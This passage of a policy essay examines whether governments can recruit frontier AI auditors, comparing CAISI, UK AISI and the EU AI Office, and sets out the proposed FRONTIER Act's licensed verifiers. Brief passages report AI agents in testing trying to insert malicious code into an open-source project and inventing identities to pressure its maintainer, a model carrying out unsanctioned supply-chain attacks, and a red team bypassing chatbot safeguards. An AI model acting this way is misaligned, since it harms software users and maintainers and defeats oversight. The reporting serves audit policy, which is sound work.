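Other limits apply to officials who want to leave government. An official negotiating for a job with a company must stop working on matters that affect it. After she leaves, section 207 of the code permanently bars her from lobbying the government for anyone else about a specific matter between named parties that she handled personally, such as a testing agreement with one developer. She may still take a job at that developer, because the ban covers contacts with government. But it could restrict the later work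 of a researcher who expects to move in and out of government.

These rules matter because an official who could raise the value of her own shares by passing a model would be a bad auditor. A private verifier would need similar rules to earn the public's trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a rule that is looser than the federal one, because it would still let auditors with a stake in the company do some of the technical work.

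### A worked job offer

Suppose a researcher at a frontier developer, an American citizen, earns $400,000 a year in salary and another $600,000 in shares. The shares vest gradually, so she receives them only if she stays. On the day she would leave, she owns shares worth $1.2 million and is due another $1.2 million over the next two years. CAISI offers her a two-year post at $197,200 a year. These figures are invented, but her total pay matches the $1 million used earlier to cost an audit team.

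If she applies in January through one of the quicker routes, she starts between April and July. If the post needs the highest clearance, she may have to wait until July at the earliest, and perhaps past the following January, or she may start on unclassified work. The wait costs her little if she can keep working at the laboratory. If she resigns as soon as she gets the offer, or the company dismisses her, six months without work costs her another $500,000.

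A recruit from an AI company sells her shares before she starts testing models, if the company lets her. She normally cannot work on her old employer's models for her first year. If she starts discussing a job there six months before her term ends, she has to recuse herself again. This leaves her six months of a two-year term to examine the company she knows best.

The table compares two years' pay at the laboratory, at CAISI and at the midpoint of METR's salary range, before tax and assuming a steady share price.

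| | Laboratory | METR's midpoint | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $800,000 | $789,000 | $394,400 |
| Newly vested shares | $1,200,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $789,000 | $394,400 |
| Loss from leaving | – | $1,211,000 | $1,605,600 |

Three-quarters of what she would lose by working at CAISI is equity, so she would be $1.2 million worse off even if the government matched her whole laboratory salary. Appointing her to a senior scientific post at $228,000 would reduce the loss by only $61,600 over the two years.

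Her loss depends more on the share price than on anything the government can offer. If the price doubled over the two years, and she would otherwise have kept all her shares, she would lose about $4 million, less whatever she earned by investing the proceeds of the sale. If the price halved, the $600,000 she saved by selling early would offset the $600,000 value of the shares she gave up, so she would lose only the difference in salary, about $406,000. People who expect AI companies to keep growing will be the most reluctant to leave, and they probably include many of the people an auditor would most like to hire.

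For some researchers, conviction can outweigh a large sum in equity. Jacob Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI two months before his shares would have vested, and that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He did not leave for a government job, though, and an agency can hardly plan its staffing around such resignations.

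### Ways round the ordinary rules

Agencies have several ways to avoid parts of this process. LawAI examined three of them closely: loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, expert or consultant appointments, and appointments under Schedule A, a list of exceptions to competitive hiring. The table also lists other routes available under general federal personnel law.

| Route | What it solves | What it leaves unsolved |
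|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Lets an agency skip ranking and veterans' preference where candidates are scarce | Pay, clearance, conflicts of interest |
| Schedule A appointment | Avoids the competitive process and allows a wide range of work | Pay; no outside employer can share the cost |
| Special salary rates | Raise pay for occupations that agencies struggle to fill | The level IV ceiling still applies |
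| Critical position pay | Allows up to $253,100, or more with the president's approval | Needs approval from outside the agency; no equity |
| Recruitment bonus | Adds up to 25 per cent of salary for each year of agreed service | A limit on total pay; no equity |
| Term post | Suits people who want to serve for a few years | Insecurity; conflicts of interest |
| Loan of staff | Lets a university or non-profit keep paying its employee and share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies |
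| Expert or consultant | Reaches people in the private sector | They may not do work that regular employees already do |
| Special government employee | Allows up to 130 days' work a year alongside an outside job | Conflict-of-interest law still applies |

The special pay routes would reduce the researcher's loss only slightly. If she were paid at the ordinary ceiling, the largest standard recruitment bonus would bring her annual pay to $246,500, and she would still lose about $1.5 million over two years. Critical position pay at $253,100 would leave her with almost the same loss. The president could approve higher pay, but an agency cannot easily build a team if it has to seek permission for each post separately.

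Loans of staff are the most promising route for a body like CAISI. A professor or non-profit researcher on loan keeps a job to return to, and often a salary above the federal ceiling. Frontier developers cannot take part, so their current employees cannot be recruited this way. LawAI suggests that Congress consider allowing them to, with safeguards against undue influence. The safeguards would have to be strong, because a company would be lending the government the people who test its own or its competitors' products.

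Special government employee status, an ethics-law category for temporary staff, raises a similar problem. It allows an adviser to keep outside work, but Section 208 still applies, so a laboratory employee on a short appointment could not test her own company's model without a waiver. The law also does not offer certificates of divestiture to special government employees. The status suits an academic who designs tests for CAISI in the summer much better than someone with a large holding in one developer.

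An agency can also contract out the work. Contracts avoid the federal pay scale and can start quickly once a framework is in place, although a large new framework takes a long time to set up. LawAI proposes keeping some experts on retainer and creating a reserve corps of people who have already passed their checks and train together, like military reservists. It argues that keeping hundreds of specialists permanently on competitive salaries would cost the government too much, and that current expertise tends to stay with people working at the frontier. This is a good case for borrowing experts in a crisis, but auditing a few companies several times a year is steady work and needs someone who remembers what the previous year's audit found.

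### The Talent Surge and the reform bills

The federal government has recruited AI staff quickly before. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a "surge" in AI talent. Agencies made more use of direct hire and excepted appointments, and central teams advertised the jobs together. The White House counted more than 150 hires by April 2024 and more than 200 by July. The pay ceiling did not change in that time, so better organisation and support from senior leaders evidently helped recruitment even without a higher ceiling.

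The numbers are weaker as evidence about frontier auditors. They covered the whole government and included people who supported AI work in other ways, such as by managing products or data. Agencies wanted most of these people to use AI or write policy on it, and few would have known how to test an unreleased model for hidden abilities.

Trump revoked the order and froze hiring on his first day in office, and within weeks agencies began dismissing probationary employees across the government. Recent recruits, including those hired in the surge, were the easiest to remove, whatever their skills. It is unclear how many of the surge recruits still work for the government. A future surge would have to persuade candidates who remember how insecure these jobs were.

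The AI Talent Act is one of two bills before Congress that address different parts of the problem. It would support specialist recruiting teams in agencies and at OPM, and make it easier for agencies to have experts assess candidates and to share the results with each other. An agency could then hire someone another agency had already assessed, which should improve screening and reduce delay. The bill would do much less about equity or the citizenship rule.

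The other, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year, twice its present budget. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, told a hearing the next month that CAISI probably needed closer to $100 million, FedScoop reported. He had proposed that figure in committee but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what CAISI would need, though the senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported it. On the earlier estimates, $100 million would more than cover 30 experts at $2 million each, computing included, but CAISI could not spend it that way because a larger budget does not raise the salary ceiling.

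### How much of the problem is pay

Officials do say that pay is a problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the same hearing that it is hard to recruit people into government, and harder still to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more elsewhere. He wanted them to come for "tours of duty", which would limit how long each person went without private-sector pay. Kratsios is close to the problem, but he was also explaining to legislators why CAISI could use more money. Figures on how many people turned down CAISI's offers, and why, would be far better evidence, but its recruitment pages do not give them.

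In the worked example, the lower federal salary accounts for only about a quarter of the researcher's loss. She would also forfeit her unvested shares if she moved to METR, or to any verifier that did not replace them. The government would pay her about $197,000 a year less than METR's midpoint salary. That gap will put off many people, particularly those with families in San Francisco, but METR has already built a team from people who gave up laboratory equity or never had any. The government has to recruit from roughly the same group at half the salary.

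The hiring process and ethics rules further reduce the number of candidates. Faster hiring and expert screening would help with people who would take the job but won't wait six months for it. The citizenship rule excludes people regardless of the terms they would accept. Conflict-of-interest law is harder to relax without damaging the audit, and private verifiers should expect to lose some candidates to conflicts of interest too.

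Politics explains more of CAISI's condition in 2026 than advocates of private verifiers usually acknowledge. Neither pay nor ethics rules stopped Burns from taking the post, but his superiors removed him within days. By the end of September, every CAISI team had stopped accepting applications, so there were no job offers for candidates to refuse over pay. These events do not show that the government would fail to recruit if it tried, but they could support private verifiers for a different reason, since a new administration cannot dismiss their staff as easily.

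The claim that public agencies cannot recruit the experts therefore overstates the limits in American law. Under the present rules, CAISI cannot match laboratory pay, employ foreign citizens or bring people in quickly. It can hire citizens who accept less money, and borrow others from universities and non-profits, if it has the budget and its superiors want it to. Lifting the pay ceiling alone would not help much, because CAISI's entire budget would pay for only ten people at $1 million each, and they would join a centre that has lost two directors since April.

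## Public bodies that have recruited AI evaluators

UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000), slightly less than the $197,200 ceiling on ordinary American federal salaries. It has still built a large technical team, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that public agencies cannot recruit the experts needed for frontier audits.

### How Britain built its institute

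UK AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join. Eleven weeks later, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the team had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, with recruits from organisations including DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research. By the end of October, its combined experience was 150 years.

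Headcounts are more informative than combined experience, a flattering measure that rises with every recruit, however junior. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024, and the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* put the number above 30 a few months later. The AI Security Institute's *About* page now gives more than 100. The AI Safety Institute's job advertisement *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* put the total, including policy and operations staff, at around 250 by April 2026.

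The taskforce borrowed some of its early experts. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford, and the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment. Still, Hogarth said the hardest part of the job was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because AI companies offered prestige and opportunities to learn as well as money. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's October report.

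*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026 published in the Indian Express, says many of the lab's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some called a "tour of duty". Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by the time of the report. Britain had therefore not found a way to keep its recruits from losing equity.

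### Allowances and exceptions

The AI Security Institute pays its technical staff more than other civil servants by adding a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary. Staff can spend the allowance like any other pay. The August 2026 copy of the institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for researchers, lists the pay bands and places the role outside the pay framework for the government's other digital specialists.

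| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At the top level, the allowance makes up almost half of the total salary. The institute also makes a pension contribution of 28.97 per cent of the base salary alone, or about £21,600 at level 7.

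These are high salaries for British public research. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, advertised a research post in defence and national security at £45,505 to £51,241 in August 2026, well below UK AISI's lowest technical band. UK AISI pays its non-technical staff less too. Its deputy director for talent and operations, who runs recruitment, finance and security and sits on the executive committee, starts at £81,000, less than a level 4 researcher earns. Its Strategy Lead post pays £54,415 to £64,995.

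The top of the scale has not kept up with the market. An advertisement copied by the job site Jobijoba in April 2025 already offered £145,000 at level 7, with a lower base and a higher allowance. METR's advertised pay rose by about 80 per cent over roughly the same period, although for different jobs. In July 2026 UK AISI sought a "pay and reward lead" to work on the allowance, retention and "non-standard reward approaches". It described these as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer, which suggests that its managers do not expect a sense of mission to be enough to keep people.

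The institute needed a separate exemption to hire faster. The British civil service normally hires through fair and open competition, but section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission, approve exceptions that the needs of the service justify. The institute approached the commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting work within a week of applying, according to the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The department argued that the work was urgent and that it could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

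The Civil Service Commission gave the AI Security Institute a "class approval", which let it appoint a small number of people without making a case for each one, within agreed limits on the type of role and how candidates were assessed. The Commission monitored these appointments and raised the number allowed once it was satisfied with the institute's reporting. It has since extended the approach to other organisations, and it publishes the senior appointments made by exception. Candidates still go through one or two skills assessments followed by two to four interviews, according to the institute's *Careers* page. Exceptions of this kind give departments access to specialists for a fixed period, so they help more with recruiting people than with keeping them.

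Britain also recruits from a wider pool than the United States. UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, whereas CAISI can employ only American citizens. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, heads one of UK AISI's red teams, which attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. He went to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Security vetting still limits what some foreign recruits can do. The middle level of clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually ten.

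### How long people stay

Several of the people who built the institute have left. Rajkumar, the department's original researcher, left in August 2024 after two years in government, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Geoffrey Irving joined from Google DeepMind in early 2024 and later became chief scientist. In 2026 he and colleagues from the institute's alignment team helped found a non-profit, Resolution, which aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. The careers page now lists Irving and Gal as former leaders.

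These cases do not establish a turnover rate, but they show that the institute competes for staff with other organisations as well as AI companies. Resolution starts with $160 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving (*Announcing our $160m grant from Coefficient Giving*), nearly twice UK AISI's annual budget of £66 million (about $88 million). Irving's departure supports the claim that a well-funded private body can attract experts whom a government struggles to keep, though Resolution will do alignment research rather than audits. Irving had worked for the government for at least two years, which is longer than many AI models remain current.

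The October 2026 budget gave the institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the same budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue. The unit will presumably need some of the same people as the institute, so the two may compete for staff.

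### A 32-step test of Claude Mythos Preview

UK AISI's tests are better evidence of its staff's ability than their CVs are. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it feared what the model could do in cyberattacks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

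The institute had already built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. The steps depend on one another, so the test measures whether a model can sustain an attack across many machines, whereas shorter hacking puzzles test one skill at a time.

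The testers gave Mythos ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It took over the whole network in three of them, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos was still improving as it approached the token limit, so the testers expected it to do better with a larger budget.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The testers could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. Mythos failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office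 part of the network, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment.

The test soon became too easy. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts. A later version of Mythos then became the first model to clear all of the institute's attack simulations, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports. An evaluator therefore has to keep building harder tests and retain the people who can build them.

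The AI Security Institute's other work in 2026 required similar skills. Davies's team bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice. In September the institute reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute, a public body, is doing the three parts of an audit that most need scarce experts: designing realistic tests, drawing out a model's full ability and attacking safeguards.

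In late July 2026, during a routine cyber test at the institute, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). The institute has since changed its security arrangements. Anthropic and OpenAI had similar failures that summer, so the incident is poor evidence that public testers are more careless than private ones.

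UK AISI does not carry out full frontier AI audits. It has no regulatory power and cannot make a company show that it followed its own safety plan. The AI minister described the institute's work to Parliament as collaboration with developers (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Companies decide what the institute sees. The Indian Express reports that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained, although the institute claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches".

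### The European AI Office

The European Union has given its regulator, the AI Office, much stronger legal powers. The office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model to check the developer's compliance when the information it has collected is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

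The Commission has had more difficulty offering attractive jobs. In May 2024 it planned a staff of more than 140 for the AI Office, and by 2025 it had more than 125. That figure includes lawyers, economists and policy officials, so fewer people than that could test a model. The office advertised many of its early technical posts for contract agents, who are temporary staff. Their basic pay starts at roughly €4,000 a month even in the highest group. Allowances and a favourable tax regime make this worth more, but it is still far below what UK AISI pays its technical staff. Recruits also normally have to be EU citizens.

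Article 92 partly makes up for this by letting the Commission appoint independent experts, including members of its scientific panel, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The AI Office already pays METR for technical assistance. The state keeps the right to demand access, and the experts work for the regulator rather than the company under examination. This weakens the argument that the state should license private verifiers because it cannot hire these people, since a government can also hire their organisations. The Commission's power to enforce these rules took effect only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well outside experts would work under it or how hard developers would resist.

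### American agencies with their own pay scales

American law also allows exceptions to the general pay scale. After hundreds of savings banks failed in the 1980s, a 1989 law let the federal banking regulators set their own salaries but required them to seek comparable pay with one another, which limits how much they outbid each other for staff. Congress later extended similar freedom to other financial regulators. Some of these agencies can pay senior specialists more than $250,000. Several also cover their costs with fees from the firms they supervise, so they do not have to ask Congress for the money each year.

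The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, gained this freedom in 2002, after about a third of its staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Fewer people left afterwards. Higher pay probably helped, but the end of the dot-com boom had also made jobs in private finance scarcer, so it is hard to say how much the law reduced departures. Lawyers, accountants and bank examiners also face a different choice from AI researchers, who may be giving up shares in a company that is growing many times over.

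The Department of Homeland Security is a closer comparison. In 2014 Congress allowed it to create a separate personnel system for cybersecurity staff. The department dropped the standard grades, tested applicants' skills directly and took market rates into account when setting pay. In exceptional cases, it can pay up to 150 per cent of the top rate on the Executive Schedule, or $379,650 at 2026 rates. That is close to the $394,500 midpoint of METR's advertised range. American law can therefore let an agency pay about as much as a leading non-profit evaluator, although the agency cannot offer equity.

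Even so, the department took seven years to launch the system, then fell short of its plan to hire 150 people in the first year. In 2025 its main cybersecurity agency lost roughly a third of its workforce amid cuts across the government. An exemption for CAISI could likewise fail to recruit or keep enough staff if officials were slow to use it or a new administration did not want the people hired.

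### Why some recruited and others struggled

Pay flexibility helps, but it cannot explain the difference between UK AISI and CAISI, because their highest ordinary salaries are almost the same. The laboratory researcher in the earlier example would take a similar pay cut to join either one. Britain does have a slight advantage, since technical salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, which makes £145,000 more competitive in London. Still, the American pay ceiling alone would not have prevented Britain's results.

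The other differences between UK AISI and CAISI are larger. UK AISI has almost nine times CAISI's budget, can hire foreigners, and won permission to bypass slow recruitment competitions. It has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, so researchers can keep running large experiments after they join. It has also kept the support of successive prime ministers, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the current one on AI. This political backing makes its claim to a public mission more believable to someone deciding whether to leave an AI laboratory.

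Some governments may not be able to do the same. UK AISI, METR and Resolution all recruit from the limited number of experts who will accept less than a laboratory would pay, and each new institute adds to the competition. Britain's success may also be partly due to starting early, when no other government had a comparable team.

AI companies promised Britain access to their models in June 2023, when its taskforce had hardly any researchers, so the access was not a result of its recruitment. A private verifier would need the same cooperation from developers unless a law or licence required them to grant access.

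## How licensed verification organisations would work

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give licensed private verifiers a legal right to examine the largest developers from the inside. State laws from 2026 are narrower. Most of these measures build on an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published in April 2023.

### Regulatory markets

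Hadfield and Clark called their idea "regulatory markets". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, summarises it as government setting the objectives and licensed private regulators competing to find the best way of meeting them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators. Government might decide, for instance, that no model should enable an amateur to shut down a hospital's computers. One regulator might test each model on a simulated hospital before release, while a competitor monitored how customers used it afterwards. A developer could hire either, and government would withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients kept releasing dangerous models.

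Hadfield and Clark were trying to avoid two failures. Legislators and officials lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules for AI, and companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. Competition would give private regulators an incentive to invest in better methods, and an agency with a fixed budget may lack that incentive.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* keeps this division of labour but makes verification voluntary. AI companies opt in for a "trusted signal" and "legal clarity". The signal is a certificate that customers can recognise. "Legal clarity" is vaguer, but in earlier proposals it meant protection from some lawsuits. A voluntary scheme has to offer benefits like these, because a company with weak safeguards would otherwise have little reason to apply.

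Regulatory markets work best where government can measure results. A food regulator, for example, can compare inspectors by counting poisonings. AI catastrophes are so rare that even a careless verifier could go years without one among its clients. The licensing office would therefore have to judge verifiers mainly by their methods, which would require technical staff.

Advocates differ in how much they rely on the recruitment argument. Ball makes it most explicitly, citing pay and computing power. King expects the market to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from AI safety institutes, but he doesn't discuss their pay. Fathom argues that government cannot keep up with the speed and complexity of the technology, and doesn't mention salaries or computing power. Britain's success in recruiting therefore weakens Ball's argument more than Fathom's.

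### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would require the largest developers to undergo outside assessment. Three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The bill defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Every company that trains one would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. Further duties depend on the revenue and AI spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

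Under the bill, a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had done so. The auditor would need relevant experience but no licence. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI, would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and practices are adequate. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the bill focuses on only a "handful of companies".

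The bill separates the compliance audit from the adequacy assessment and reserves the licence for the adequacy assessment, which is harder. This makes sense because the compliance audit needs less AI expertise.

King, who supports the bill, points out two gaps. A research company could spend far more than $10 billion and escape the IVO requirement because it had nothing to sell yet. The Commerce Department could also raise the computing threshold but never lower it, so a developer that learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power might fall outside the law altogether. He proposes covering any company that meets either the revenue or the spending test, and letting officials lower the computing threshold as well as raise it.

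### What the verifier would have to judge

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The assessment covers both the models a developer releases and those it uses only internally.

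The IVO would then decide whether, given the developer's precautions, the model's expected benefits outweigh the expected harm from catastrophes. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $50 billion a year and the worst plausible disaster would cost $10 trillion. If the annual chance of that disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion a year and the model passes, but if the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and it fails. Current tests cannot reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

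This standard also allows a more useful model to pose more risk, so someone has to estimate how useful each model is. Experts in hacking and elicitation are not especially qualified to do that. The bill gives verifiers a formula, but the people who estimate its inputs will largely decide how much danger the public has to accept. The Commerce Department could narrow their discretion through regulations, because the bill requires it to set minimum requirements for both the frameworks and the assessments.

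### Getting and losing a licence

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the licensing office and have 180 days after enactment to write its rules. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests and measures, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers make them, and how it would keep up with new technology. The plan would also name any subcontractors and describe the technical qualifications of the people doing the work. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate.

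Subcontracting makes it easier for organisations that cannot do everything themselves to get a licence. For example, an accounting firm could hold the licence and hire METR for capability tests and a biosecurity group for biological risks, but the firm would remain fully responsible for the result. This is close to the "dream team" that Brundage imagined.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proved misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously weakened its work, or if it lost its independence. An IVO could also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

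That defence gives a verifier a strong reason to look for weaknesses, but it may also encourage very long reports. An IVO that lists every conceivable defect is more likely to have included the relevant one if an accident happens. Company managers and officials would have to work out which of its 80 recommendations mattered.

### A year under the bill

Suppose the developer in the earlier audit example has earned $9 billion and spent $20 billion on AI in the past 36 months, so it has to hire an IVO. It chooses one of the licensed organisations and agrees a fee.

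The IVO can demand timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and any other information it reasonably needs. The company may impose security and confidentiality rules, but only if they are narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In an ordinary compliance audit, by contrast, the company could stop the auditor from taking notes or copying documents. The IVO must describe any important limits on its access in its report.

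On 1 March the IVO sends its report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company has less chance to soften the findings before officials read them. The lead assessor signs a statement that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing important. The IVO has found that the company followed its framework, but that hundreds of employees could use a new model before anyone had tested how well it could hack. It recommends testing earlier and strictly limiting staff access until the tests are complete.

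By 15 March, 14 days after receiving the report, the company has to tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do. It agrees to test earlier but refuses to limit staff access because this would slow its research. The IVO has seven days, until 22 March, to give a signed opinion on this response, which it judges inadequate. By 31 March, 30 days after receiving the report, the company has to send the opinion to the Under Secretary with a summary of the main findings, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report.

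The public might still not learn that the company had rejected half of the advice, because the duty to publish covers the report of 1 March but not the IVO's later opinion. The bill also exempts material disclosed to the Under Secretary from freedom-of-information requests. This is a serious weakness, because the opinion is the clearest assessment of whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

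Under the bill, the company would face fines of up to $1 million a day for withholding access, missing a deadline or misleading officials in its post-assessment report. The bill sets no express penalty for declining a recommendation. But the licensing rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so the Under Secretary might be able to close this gap. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time.

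Suppose that on 10 June the IVO learns that a new internal model can break into well-defended networks, and decides that its March findings no longer hold. It has until 17 June to send a supplementary report to the company and the Under Secretary. The company then has seven days to respond, the IVO has another seven to assess the response, and the company must send both documents to the Under Secretary within 21 days of receiving the report. The next ordinary report is due by 1 September, because the IVO must produce one at least every six months.

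If the IVO decides that the new model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, sale or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Breaking an order could cost the company $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Because the IVO could not suspend the model itself, the Secretary would have to decide within days, without much technical help, whether its warning was right.

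More than two years could pass between enactment and a developer's first assessment. The Commerce Department would have about six months to write the rules and would then need time to consider applications. Very large developers would have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, and the first report could take another six months. By then, a developer's current models would probably be obsolete.

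### Pay and computing power under the bill

The FRONTIER Act does not set verifiers' pay, give them public money or entitle them to a given amount of computing power. Its only fee would be charged to large developers to cover the cost of registering them. The bill also does not fund the licensing office. Section 7 would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out of the market.

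Congress would be creating demand for verifiers without guaranteeing a supply. Existing very large developers would have one year to hire an IVO, but that year would start only when the Under Secretary licensed one with the capacity to take on work. They would therefore face no deadline if no competent organisation applied.

Developers could afford to pay verifiers well. On the earlier estimate, an organisation with 30 experts at $1 million each would cost about $30.6 million a year. If it assessed five developers twice a year, it would need about $3.1 million per report, or $6.1 million a year from each developer. A company at the spending threshold spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the fee would be less than 0.2 per cent of that. Even if three rival IVOs shared the five clients and each kept 30 experts, the average cost per developer would be about $18.4 million a year,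 or 0.6 per cent of its AI spending.

Making audits compulsory removes much of the earlier doubt about whether fees could support pay that competes with the labs', but it doesn't ensure that they will. King thinks competition would reward good verifiers, since no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer that wants a quick and cheap assessment has little reason to pay for the world's best elicitation team, which would probably find more problems. Unless the licensing office sets a high standard for staff qualifications, competition could push pay below what METR offers now.

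The bill doesn't restrict licences to non-profits, so a for-profit IVO could also offer its staff shares. But shares in a verifier with five possible clients are unlikely to rise as fast as shares in a frontier developer, so they would only partly compensate a researcher for the equity she gave up.

The bill addresses access to models more fully than pay. A verifier that needs a million queries to draw out a model's full ability could argue that these queries are part of the access it reasonably needs, and a developer that refused would risk a daily fine. This is much better than relying on donated credits that the developer can cut off. But the bill leaves open who pays for the queries and how fast the developer must process them.

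A public agency would benefit just as much from a right of access backed by fines, and the European Commission already has similar powers under Article 92 of the AI Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private verifier's advantages over an agency would be freedom from federal pay and hiring rules and the ability to charge its clients. The third premise of the recruitment argument is that private bodies can offer pay that competes with the labs'. The bill permits them to do so but does nothing to ensure that they can.

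### Legal protection for verifiers and developers

An IVO that held a government licence when it assessed a model would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving that model, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The person suing would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the bill and the regulations would not legally count as having committed wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of the term from the federal law that protects makers of pandemic vaccines and treatments.

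There is a good argument for giving evaluators some protection from liability. The bill's threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion of damage, about 14 times the $71 million that METR recently raised. A single successful claim could bankrupt almost any specialist evaluator, and most would not accept that risk for a fee of a few million dollars. Insurers would struggle to price the risk because they have no record of similar claims. Without protection, only very large firms might apply for licences, and they have less experience testing frontier models.

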